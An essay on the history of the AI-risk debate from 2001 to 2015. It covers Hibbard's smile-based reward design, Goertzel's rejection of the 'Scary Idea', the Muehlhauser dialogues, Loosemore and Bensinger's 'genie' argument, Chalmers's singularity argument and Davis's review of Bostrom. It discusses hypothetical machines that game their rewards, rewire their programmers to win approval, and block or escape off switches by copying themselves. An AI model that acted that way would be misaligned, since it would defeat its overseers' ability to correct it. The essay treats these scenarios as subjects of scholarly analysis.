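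Many ways of sorting pictures into "smile" and "not a smile" can agree with the same labeled examples. A black-and-white picture of two by two dots can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a person labels ten of the forms, 2⁶ = 64 sortings still agree with every label. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning in *Magical Categories* to a picture of 256 by 256 dots, which has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible forms.

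Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. He had never found the story's original source and said it might not be true. The network correctly sorted photographs it had not seen in training, but then failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same photographs.

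Three days later, Hibbard gave his own best reply. He argued that people constantly rely on each other to classify things alike, which is how they know what others mean. In his view, if a machine's classifications are reinforced when they agree with people's, a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with people, at least where they agree among themselves, as they do that a tiny smiley face is not a human being. In his 2004 version, one part of the machine learned continuously from people what counted as happiness, while another part learned how to bring it about.

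Hibbard had a good answer to the calculation. The 64 sortings are not equally likely, because every learning method is biased toward some of them, and a method good enough for general intelligence might well have biases close to ours. His answer to the danger was weaker. Yudkowsky had already replied that a machine rewarded for human agreement might count "tiny molecular speakers" chirping approval as agreement. Once a machine is powerful, it searches for whatever scores highest instead of only sorting the pictures it happens to see.

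Later research on neural networks supports both men. Networks trained on enough photographs now recognise smiles about as people do, as Hibbard expected. But from 2013 researchers showed that a deliberate search can find pictures that an otherwise accurate network confidently misclassifies, though a person never would. A machine that worked to raise the output of its own recogniser would be doing this kind of search.

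In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that his idea was wrong because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This was not the reason Yudkowsky had given most often. Hibbard credited the point to Marcus Hutter, the theorist who devised AIXI, and to Daniel Dewey, and he declared the smiley-face argument "moot". But Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2003 with his example of a euphoric drug. He had also written in *Magical Categories* that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The two men were therefore closer than one would gather from Hibbard's paper. Both thought the 2001 design would go badly wrong, but they still disagreed about whether a machine would misclassify a smile.

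### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's company and the Singularity Institute jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of the institute's director of research. He was still an adviser in October 2010, when he wrote a blog post about his AGI work and readers influenced by the institute filled the comments with warnings. One commenter told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

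In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but rejected the stronger claim that advanced AGI without a proof of its safety was "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for that claim, so he put one together himself from four premises. LessWrong members discussed his post at length.

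| Premise | Goertzel's view | Reply on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people | Plausible, but great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings | Human psychopaths are intelligent and lack empathy |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an approximate copy may soon diverge from them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and are fairly robust | The difficulty is making the copy at all, and programmers will settle for crude substitutes |
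| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but only after a gradual rise to an obviously human level | Whoever spends less time checking each new version will improve faster |
| A hard takeoff from an AGI not proven friendly will probably end badly | Unknown until people experiment with early AGIs | Programs nearly always have bugs in the parts that nobody has tested |

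Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. He objected that his opponents had shown a disaster to be possible but spoke as if they had shown it to be likely. If, for example, the chance of a hard takeoff is 30% and the chance that it ends badly is 50%, the chance of a disaster by this route is 15%. That is too low to justify telling a researcher that his success will almost certainly kill everyone, but it is far higher than the risk people accept from any other technology. Because Goertzel gave no figure for either chance, he had a strong case against calling disaster likely but a weak case for continuing AGI research.

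He also criticized the idea of proving an AI safe. A mathematical proof about an ideal computer might not hold for a real one, because scientists may later revise their understanding of the physical laws that govern it. Nobody knew how to define "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He had designed a system, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would be partly unpredictable.

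At least one LessWrong member conceded most of this. The member thought a complete proof was out of reach, because nobody had ever proved anything about a program that complex, but saw a continuous range between a proof and hoping for the best. The member also thought AI researchers published everything and took no precautions. Goertzel's objections to a full proof don't count against taking some precautions short of one.

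Goertzel had asked for a written argument, and nobody in the discussion could point to a short, systematic one. Some critics found it odd that he claimed not to have seen the argument, since his summary matched what they had been reading for years. One reader said that a single link would have refuted Goertzel and that, without one, the institute should treat writing the argument down as urgent. Others offered Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter, but a reader searched it and did not find the argument Goertzel had asked for. A critic of Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint a year earlier, in the dispute about the AAAI panel, but Goertzel was a former colleague who knew the material.

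Goertzel proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then form a theory from the results and decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He thought most AI researchers would find this sensible, and he was probably right.

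The plan to learn from early systems relies on two conditions. Those systems must improve slowly enough for people to study them, and their behaviour must be a guide to that of stronger ones. Yudkowsky's example of the smiles challenged the second condition, because his machine pleases people for as long as it is too weak to do anything else. Goertzel did not address that case in his post. Robot toddlers could have shown whether machines pick up human values from ordinary contact, but not whether they would keep those values once they were powerful enough to do without people.

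### Grandmothers and grants

Goertzel also considered the harm of not building AGI. Many people die every day, and he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and extend life. In reply to the comment about the Holocaust, he wrote that his view was closer to the opposite, and that people who hold back useful AGI out of speculative worry are "killing my grandma". He added that nanotechnology, biotechnology and more limited forms of AI could also wipe out humanity, and that people might need AGI to protect them. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

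Eray Ozkural, an AGI researcher who also answered Kruel, protested that the institute's supporters were making AGI code look like a nuclear warhead, and asked if they were trying to stop researchers from getting any funding. A LessWrong commenter thought such complaints were common and suggested that AAAI might also see the institute as amateurs spreading fear about everyone else's work.

The fear was understandable, because AGI researchers already struggled to fund work that mainstream AI regarded as premature. But there is little sign that by 2010 anyone had lost a grant because of the warnings. Goertzel wrote that only a small part of the futurist community believed the Scary Idea, and the institute had helped fund his project. The arguments grew heated because the institute was asking AGI researchers to give up the work they had built their careers on, and it had not yet written down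 its reasons in a form they could check.

The 2010 dispute ended without agreement, but it made the difference between the two sides clearer. Some time later, Goertzel called it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. A LessWrong reader asked why he was not more alarmed about his own project. Another replied that the disagreement was now technical, since Goertzel expected an AI with roughly the right goals to turn out well, while the institute's supporters thought the goals had to be very precise.

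### The dialogues of 2012

In 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, tried a calmer approach, holding written dialogues with Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard that each began with a search for common ground. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) started from six statements that Goertzel and Wang had also accepted in slightly different words. These included the claims that AGI is likely this century, that it poses an existential risk but could also be the best thing that ever happens to people, and that a good result will take careful effort. The three critics had accepted much more of the institute's case than the AAAI panel had.

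Goertzel's dialogue with Muehlhauser began in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) first lists their shared beliefs, then presents Goertzel's doubts about "technical rationality", the institute's ideal of a mind that reasons by probability theory and chooses by expected utility. Goertzel had spent years designing machines with limited time and memory, and he was not convinced that the ideal was a good guide to them. This matters because Omohundro's argument about self-protection depends on advanced machines behaving like that ideal.

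Wang took this doubt furthest. He taught computer science at Temple University and defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources. A system like that never stops learning and keeps deriving new goals from what it learns. Its designers decide where it starts, but its experience largely determines what it later pursues, as with a child. Wang concluded that nobody could guarantee an AGI's friendliness through its initial design. Its makers would have to educate it well, and they could only learn how by working with real systems, so they could not have a complete theory of safety before they started building.

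The obvious reply to Wang is Omohundro's argument that a machine will protect its current goal, which would make its initial goal matter a great deal. Wang could answer that this describes a machine with one fixed scoring rule, and that his kind of system has none. If he is right, the institute was trying to solve the wrong problem. But his position isn't reassuring, because he showed that a guarantee might be impossible, not that people would be safe without one. A machine whose goals drift with experience is harder to trust than one whose goals stay fixed, and a badly raised child does not become far more capable than everyone else, as a machine might.

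Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down work on AI's capabilities. Hibbard thought slowing capabilities work was impossible, because businesses, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all wanted better AI. Muehlhauser answered in April 2012 that "a select few individuals" were doing the most promising AGI work, and that if a few of them changed their minds, key insights might arrive decades later. He cited Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. He also suggested getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but acknowledged that this could start an arms race.

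This partly explains why the institute argued so much with researchers at the edge of the field. If a handful of AGI researchers were going to make the breakthrough, persuading them was more urgent than persuading a professor of computer vision. This plan was reasonable only if the institute had picked the right people. The advances in machine perception that Selman described in 2015 came mainly from university groups and large companies working on neural networks, not from projects like OpenCog.

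### Would a machine accept human extinction?

In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard gave a new version of an earlier argument, writing that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser generally agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to adopt human values as its goal to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

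Hibbard then narrowed his claim. He acknowledged that it is difficult to turn one person's values into a scoring rule and to combine the rules of many people, and that no solution will be perfect. But he argued that every reasonable person rates human extinction as the worst outcome, so any adequate way of combining their values will do the same, even if it gets many details wrong. He concluded that a machine with such a rule would not take people apart for their atoms, because the loss would outweigh any gain.

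Muehlhauser objected that most people think there are fates worse than death, and that some philosophers, such as David Benatar, hold that it would be better if people had never existed. He added that programmers would have to define "human", which is hard for people with severe brain injuries or minds copied into computers. Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and dismissed Benatar as unrepresentative. He agreed that a badly specified rule would be dangerous and asked how narrow the target was. Muehlhauser replied that people would hate many futures in which they survive, such as life in a zoo run by machines.

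Hibbard made a good point against the claim that any small error in a machine's values leads to extinction. An error in weighing one person's happiness against another's would probably leave the ban on extinction intact. But he assumed a machine that already had a rule derived from human values, and Muehlhauser thought building such a machine was most of the difficulty. When Muehlhauser asked why he was less worried, Hibbard cited "different intuitions" and said he had no proof of a solution.

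Hibbard worried more about a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for them. He criticised the AAAI panel's report because he thought its members had considered only AI escaping all human control. His dialogue with Muehlhauser ended amicably in July 2012, with their disagreement clarified. Muehlhauser feared well-meaning builders who make mistakes at least as much as selfish ones, while Hibbard thought the selfish ones were the greater danger.

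### Loosemore and the genie

The worst of the four disputes centred on Muehlhauser's remark about capability and motivation. Loosemore had attacked the institute's scenarios for some time. In a 2014 paper, he argued against one in which a superintelligent machine that is supposed to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, although they beg it not to.

1. Such a machine would understand what its makers meant by "happy".
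2. It would therefore know that its programmed goal was a clumsy attempt to express their meaning, and that the drip was not what they wanted.
3. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat whatever it deduced from the programmed goal as beyond question, even with plain evidence of a mistake.
4. A machine that treated its own conclusions like that would blunder in everything else too, and would never become capable enough to threaten anyone.

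Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was by then called, had already answered an earlier version in a 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a machine can have correct beliefs about what someone intends without letting that intention decide what it does. Programmers set a machine's goal early on, while it is still too weak to understand them. When it later understands what they meant, it uses that knowledge to pursue the goal it already has.

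On this account, the third step is wrong because it treats two kinds of error as one. A machine that ignores evidence about bridges will build bridges that collapse, but one that ignores evidence about its makers' wishes may still achieve everything it is trying to do. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood something. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection had no intentions for anyone to respect, but it shows that learning where a motive came from need not change the motive.

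If programmers want the machine to act on its understanding, they have to write a goal that refers to that understanding, such as "do what we mean". Bensinger thought this idea was promising but hard to carry out. Loosemore thought the remedy was simpler. Checking code would make the machine ask the programmers, before it carries out a plan, whether they intended it. They would say no to the smiley faces, and the machine would drop the plan. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might abduct the programmers and rewire their brains so that they say yes.

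Whether that answer works depends on how the check is built. If the machine needs approval for every plan, it has to ask before the abduction, and the programmers will refuse. If it instead earns a higher score for each yes, it has a reason to get the yes by any means, just as Hibbard's machine has a reason to get smiles. Loosemore was therefore right that a designer could block this disaster. But as the institute had originally argued, the designer has to choose the first design, and define what counts as a plan and an honest answer, while the machine is still too weak to help.

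The two sides also had different machines in mind. Bensinger's stores its goal separately from its knowledge, so its knowledge can grow while the goal stays the same. Loosemore preferred designs in which many weak pieces of knowledge constrain one another and no single piece decides the outcome. Such a machine might never choose a plan that contradicts nearly everything it knows about people. He may have been right about these designs, but they would be safe only if their builders balanced the constraints correctly, and his argument would not make other designs safe.

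Loosemore repeated his argument in 2014 as a refutation of what he considered the institute's fallacies, a year after Bensinger had explained why he thought it failed. The dispute ended with neither side accepting the other's description of the machine they were arguing about. Ernest Davis, a mainstream computer scientist at New York University, made a related argument when he reviewed Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

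## How did academic AI researchers answer Chalmers and Bostrom in print?

Goertzel, Hibbard and Loosemore argued with the Singularity Institute mostly on blogs and mailing lists, which academics had little reason to read. The philosopher Chalmers took the subject to an academic journal in *The Singularity* (2010), which he wrote after speaking at the institute's 2009 conference. He suspected that academics had resisted the idea because it seemed speculative, and he called their resistance "a shame".

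Chalmers's paper drew replies partly because the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* asked for them. The journal printed 26 commentaries, with contributions from eight AI researchers. Chalmers had also set out his argument in numbered premises, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The chairs of the AAAI panel had not set out numbered premises in 2009.

### Chalmers's argument

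Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

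Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these generous limits because earlier forecasts had been much bolder. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

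To support the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same faster.

The second premise rests on "extendible methods", which are easily improved ways of making intelligent systems. Reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not make the resulting children more intelligent. Programming and machine learning probably are, since engineers usually find improvements soon after a program first works.

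The third premise contains the intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

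Nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale that covers people, mice and future machines. Chalmers therefore restated his explosion argument without mentioning intelligence. It starts with any ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. If large increases in programming ability also increase something people care about, such as scientific reasoning, both will explode. He admitted that the choice of scale still matters, because growth that looks explosive on one scale can look modest on a logarithmic one.

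### McDermott and the shrinking gains

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had given Chalmers comments on his paper before it was published. In his published commentary, McDermott rejected the third premise and saw little reason to think AI++ was possible. Chalmers reported in *The Singularity* (2012), his reply to the 26 commentaries, that McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases reaches a limit when each is exponentially smaller than the last.

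In a simple example, two families of machines both start with a score of 100, and the first new machine in each is 10% better than its maker. Every later gain in one family is also 10%, while in the other each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

| Generation | Constant gains of 10% | Gains that halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
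| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

Each generation of the second family is better than the last, as Good's argument requires, but the family never passes 121.4, only about a fifth above where it started. Both families look the same after one generation, so when a machine first designed a better one, people would not be able to tell which kind of growth they were watching.

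Whether shrinking gains produce a ceiling depends on how quickly they shrink. If the first gain is 10% and the nth is 1/n as large (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the score grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. A machine counts as the next step in Chalmers's series only if it improves on its maker by at least a fixed amount, set by the first step. A gain of 5% after a gain of 10% therefore doesn't count as a step, and the halving series is not a counterexample to the logic. Chalmers is right about that, but a definition cannot guarantee that the next machine will exist. He still needs the claim that every machine can build a successor that improves on it by the required amount, and that claim comes from the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, the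 right-hand column shows what could happen instead.

Chalmers gave little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, a computer in one case and nothing important in the other. The example shows that what designers produce can differ much more than their abilities do. But the thesis is about designers who build better designers, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

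McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where one small improvement is enough, and that he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods from there. In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) went further and claimed that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly even when they are large, and NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, in which case some NP problems have no method that is fast on every large case.

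Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Singularity Institute agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but replied that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing perfectly. Muehlhauser sent the reply to McDermott and reported that McDermott agreed with it. Such agreement was rare in these disputes, but it did not settle the worry about shrinking gains, which does not depend on whether P equals NP. Because of a miscommunication, the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary, and he put a corrected version on his website.

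Chalmers's better answer to the ceiling itself was that even if machines stopped becoming more intelligent just above the human level, they could still be faster and more numerous. McDermott allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems. Chalmers imagined a system that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in years, and he thought it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. A machine stuck at 121 could therefore still be dangerous, but this argument relies on faster hardware and many copies rather than on self-improvement.

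McDermott thought environmental catastrophe was a more important topic than the singularity, followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, and that millions could still think about the environment.

### The other commentaries

Chalmers counted only two wholehearted sceptics among the eight AI researchers, McDermott and Igor Aleksander. Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber thought a singularity likely, and Ben Goertzel, Murray Shanahan and Roman Yampolskiy were sympathetic. The journal had invited the commentators, and several had built careers on general AI, so their balance of views does not reflect opinion in the field. Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of the human mind. Chalmers answered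 that engineers might simulate a brain, or let a machine learn, without understanding the result.

None of the commentators examined the proportionality thesis closely, which Chalmers found mildly disappointing. The best test of it came from a teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley, who suggested applying Good's argument to teaching. If people could train a teacher better than any alive, that teacher could train a better one still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which few people would expect. Chalmers thought that a teacher who is 10% better might not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain might limit the gains. He suggested that designing machines might differ from teaching in these respects, but that depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true of machines.

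The philosopher Thorstad has since argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that Chalmers and Bostrom both relied on growth assumptions they had not supported well enough. One piece of evidence for this view is that exponentially better hardware has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. That comparison depends partly on the choice of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic and a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent. McDermott and Chalmers had no data to argue about in 2012, but about half of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, is empirical.

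### Davis's review of *Superintelligence*

Ernest Davis, who studies common-sense reasoning, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. He had clearly read the book with care. He called its first three chapters the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and he thanked Muehlhauser, among others, for comments on the review.

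Davis thought the rest of the book had serious flaws. He summarised Bostrom's fear that soon after a machine matches human intelligence, perhaps within hours, it may become immensely more intelligent and gain control of the world. In his summary, even a machine told to prove a theorem might turn the galaxy into computers, and one told to make exactly a million paperclips might use up the universe's resources checking its count.

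Rob Bensinger, who had answered Loosemore two years earlier, replied in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, calling the review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's core assumptions. But he complained that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims, since Bostrom never said that building an intelligent machine would be easy or that a machine would be omnipotent. A reader with little connection to MIRI, however, concluded in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* that Davis did not significantly misrepresent the book.

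### Intelligence and speed

Davis first objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single number that can grow almost without bound, and even wrote differential equations for it. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought the case for a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence was much weaker without it. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, had pointed out that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis agreed, but did not think it followed that machines would cross the smaller gap quickly, because researchers might know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about abilities everyone shares.

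Bensinger answered with Chalmers's version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with programming ability. This addresses the complaint about a single number, but not Davis's doubt about speed, which is close to McDermott's. Bensinger listed five questions that he thought would decide the matter, including whether each improvement would lead to faster ones or the process would repeatedly stall, and whether the rise would take hours, months or decades. He reported that Bostrom expected a fast or moderate rise, but he did not show that this was correct.

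### Intelligence and power

Davis next objected that more intelligence need not bring correspondingly more power. Humanity's spectacular rise followed a comparatively small increase in brain size, while much larger earlier increases had given our ancestors no such power. Bostrom expected the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of a person to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He also thought Bostrom credited the machine with nearly unlimited ability to invent technology, manipulate people and defeat eight billion opponents.

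He dismissed extra speed as a route to superintelligence, because a machine ten times slower can do the same things in ten times the time. Bensinger replied that saving time was exactly what worried Bostrom. A group of artificial scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and some 2,700 years in a day. Bensinger argued that someone who took modern knowledge and technology back a thousand years could conceivably become dominant.

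Bensinger is right that speed matters, but his figures are for the speed of thinking, not of scientific research. A bacterial culture that takes a day to grow still takes a day, however fast the scientist thinks. He accepted a version of this in a note, writing that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it could matter more than how fast the machine thinks.

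Davis gave his own example four years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He said that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius sent to them from 2019, however much he knew. Davis's genius has only his knowledge, whereas Bensinger's traveller also brings technology. An advanced AI would fall somewhere between the two, depending on what its owners had connected it to and how many people would act on its instructions. Davis's objection works against the claim that intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, but less well against a machine that already runs laboratories, factories or financial markets.

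### Teaching a machine ethics

Davis objected most strongly to Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethical goals is very hard. Bostrom had pointed out that programmers must ultimately define moral terms in the primitive operations of a computer. Davis replied that people had once argued in the same way that machines could never be intelligent. He added that a master manipulator of the kind Bostrom imagined would need to understand what people consider moral, and he found it "hard to see" what would then stop its makers from getting it to follow that morality.

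Davis's remark is close to Loosemore's claim, and Bensinger again answered that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. The remark is wrong as a claim about what follows from understanding alone.

Besides understanding, Davis wanted a minimum standard that would keep the machine from killing or enslaving people. He proposed choosing a set of admirable people who were dead, so that the machine could not manipulate them, and relying on the biographies it had read to teach it what they were like. Its makers would then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He did not offer this as a theory of ethics or a guide to daily decisions.

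Bensinger found Davis's use of dead people interesting, and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie a machine's values to something fixed at a particular time. Bensinger's objection concerned when to give the instruction. If programmers give it before the machine understands people, they must define "admirable" and "disapprove" in code. If they wait until it understands, they need a machine that already follows instructions honestly, which is what they were trying to build. Davis accepted that his proposal was impossible without "an AI with a very powerful understanding", but said the same of Bostrom's solutions.

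Developers train today's language models in roughly the order Davis assumed. The models first learn a great deal about human morality from text, and further training then teaches them to follow instructions. This makes it easy to state Davis's rule to a machine in plain English, but the machine may not follow the rule in situations its training did not cover, so Bensinger's question about trust remains.

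Davis had asked why anyone would assume that researchers will solve computer vision, a hard problem, but not ethics. Bensinger replied with another argument that Davis had not anticipated. He said that researchers can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about ethical questions, which makes progress harder to judge. He added that getting ethics wrong does not make an AI less powerful, so competition does not eliminate the AIs that get it wrong.

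Davis's most durable point was his objection to Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than ours. He thought this dangerous because a machine free to work out ethics for itself might conclude, like the giant king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that human beings are vermin. He wrote that he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. The year 1700 was a poor choice for a standard meant to prevent slavery, since many respected people then approved of it. This shows that it matters a great deal which dead people the designers pick, but it does not justify letting the machine decide.

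### The off switch and the limits Davis accepted

Davis thought it easy to build a robot that people could always turn off. Its makers could hide a device inside it that cuts the power on a signal, or sets off a small grenade, and the robot would be unable to find or block it. This directly answers Omohundro's example of a chess robot, which has a reason to block its off switch but might be unable to. Bensinger replied only that shutdown buttons would need to be combined with solutions to other problems, such as keeping a self-modifying machine's goals stable. A stronger reply would have been that software can be copied, an advantage on Bostrom's list, so destroying one machine would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

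In 2019 Davis named two exceptions of his own. People might make themselves depend on a machine, for example by letting it control the power grid, so that turning it off became very damaging. Malicious people might also build machines that nobody could turn off.

He was more open to restricting research than the dispute suggests. He had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, though he thought they would not affect research for a long time. He criticized Bostrom for treating superintelligence as something people had to accept. In 2019 he said researchers should not build self-replicating or conscious machines at all, which he considered more conservative than trying to make them safe.

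Davis still put the chance that autonomous AI would be a major problem within two hundred years at under 1%. He said he would shorten his forecast if machines made startling progress in understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it. Language models now do this routinely. That weakens the part of his confidence that came from expecting such AI to be far off, but not his arguments about power or ethics.

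### Dietterich and Horvitz in 2015

Two senior members of the field gave their own assessment in October 2015. Thomas Dietterich, by then the president of AAAI, and Horvitz had both served on the 2009 panel. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, wrote for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine that reaches computer scientists of every kind. They urged the field to concentrate on five risks that were already appearing as people gave AI systems important decisions:

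| Risk | Example or concern |
|---|---|
| Bugs | A system trained on data behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker alters the training data or the system's stated preferences |
| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing |
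| Social and economic effects | Automation widens the gap between economic output and typical wages |

The third risk is named after the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a spell working and cannot stop it. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many scenarios of superintelligence out of control were variations on this tale, because in each case people had given the machine a poor instruction. They argued that a system should therefore reason about what people intend, judge whether most people would consider an action reasonable, and stop to ask when it is unsure. This treated the AI risk thinkers' worry about goals as an ordinary engineering problem. But the makers of a self-driving car can correct a mistake before its next trip, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depended on a machine that becomes too powerful to correct before anyone notices the mistake.

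Dietterich and Horvitz doubted an intelligence explosion for a reason the 2009 report had not given. They wrote that it runs against what researchers know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and it includes the question of P and NP, so the objection resembles McDermott's theorem. They did not name a specific result or explain how these limits would stop a machine from surpassing people, who face the same limits. They acknowledged that nobody had explored the question formally in depth and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

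They also wrote that an autonomous system would not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if people gave it access to weapons, financial markets or machines that make biological molecules. The dispute between Davis and Bensinger about whether intelligence brings power doesn't apply to that scenario, because people give the system its power.

Dietterich and Horvitz's tone had changed since the panel. They wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" loss of control, even if they judged the risk very small and distant. They called for deeper study of superintelligence, and for safety practices if the study found a significant risk. They wanted a "two-way channel" with the public, whereas the panel had mostly planned to explain and reassure. They cited Bostrom's book and Good's paper.

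Part of the change happened within 2015. In January the two men had published a guest post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which brings computer scientists together to plan research. LessWrong members argued over what was probably this post. One had presented it as playing down the risk to human existence, another called this unfair, and the first replied by quoting a line that placed AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction". That line does not appear in the October article.

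In their 2015 article, Dietterich and Horvitz still put near-term problems first and described the people worried about human survival as mostly from outside computer science. Yampolskiy, one of Chalmers's commentators, later catalogued objections to AI risk arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He counted a preference for short-term concerns as a type of scepticism and used the 2009 report as an example of sceptical opinion. By that standard the 2015 article is also sceptical, but it asked researchers to study superintelligence, which Davis's review had not done.

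## What was said in the press and in public debates in 2014 and 2015?

Few people outside universities read the journals in which McDermott and Davis had replied to Chalmers and Bostrom. The wider public heard about the dispute through the Hollywood thriller *Transcendence*. On 1 May 2014, while the film was in cinemas, the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Over the next eighteen months, several famous people warned about AI, several leading AI researchers told the public not to worry, and reporters often presented this as a contest between the two groups.

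### The warnings of 2014

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They reasoned that no law of physics prevents people from arranging matter to compute better than a human brain does. They considered Good's idea of an explosive rise in machine intelligence possible but gave no date for it. They argued that people would prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was seriously studying the dangers of AI.

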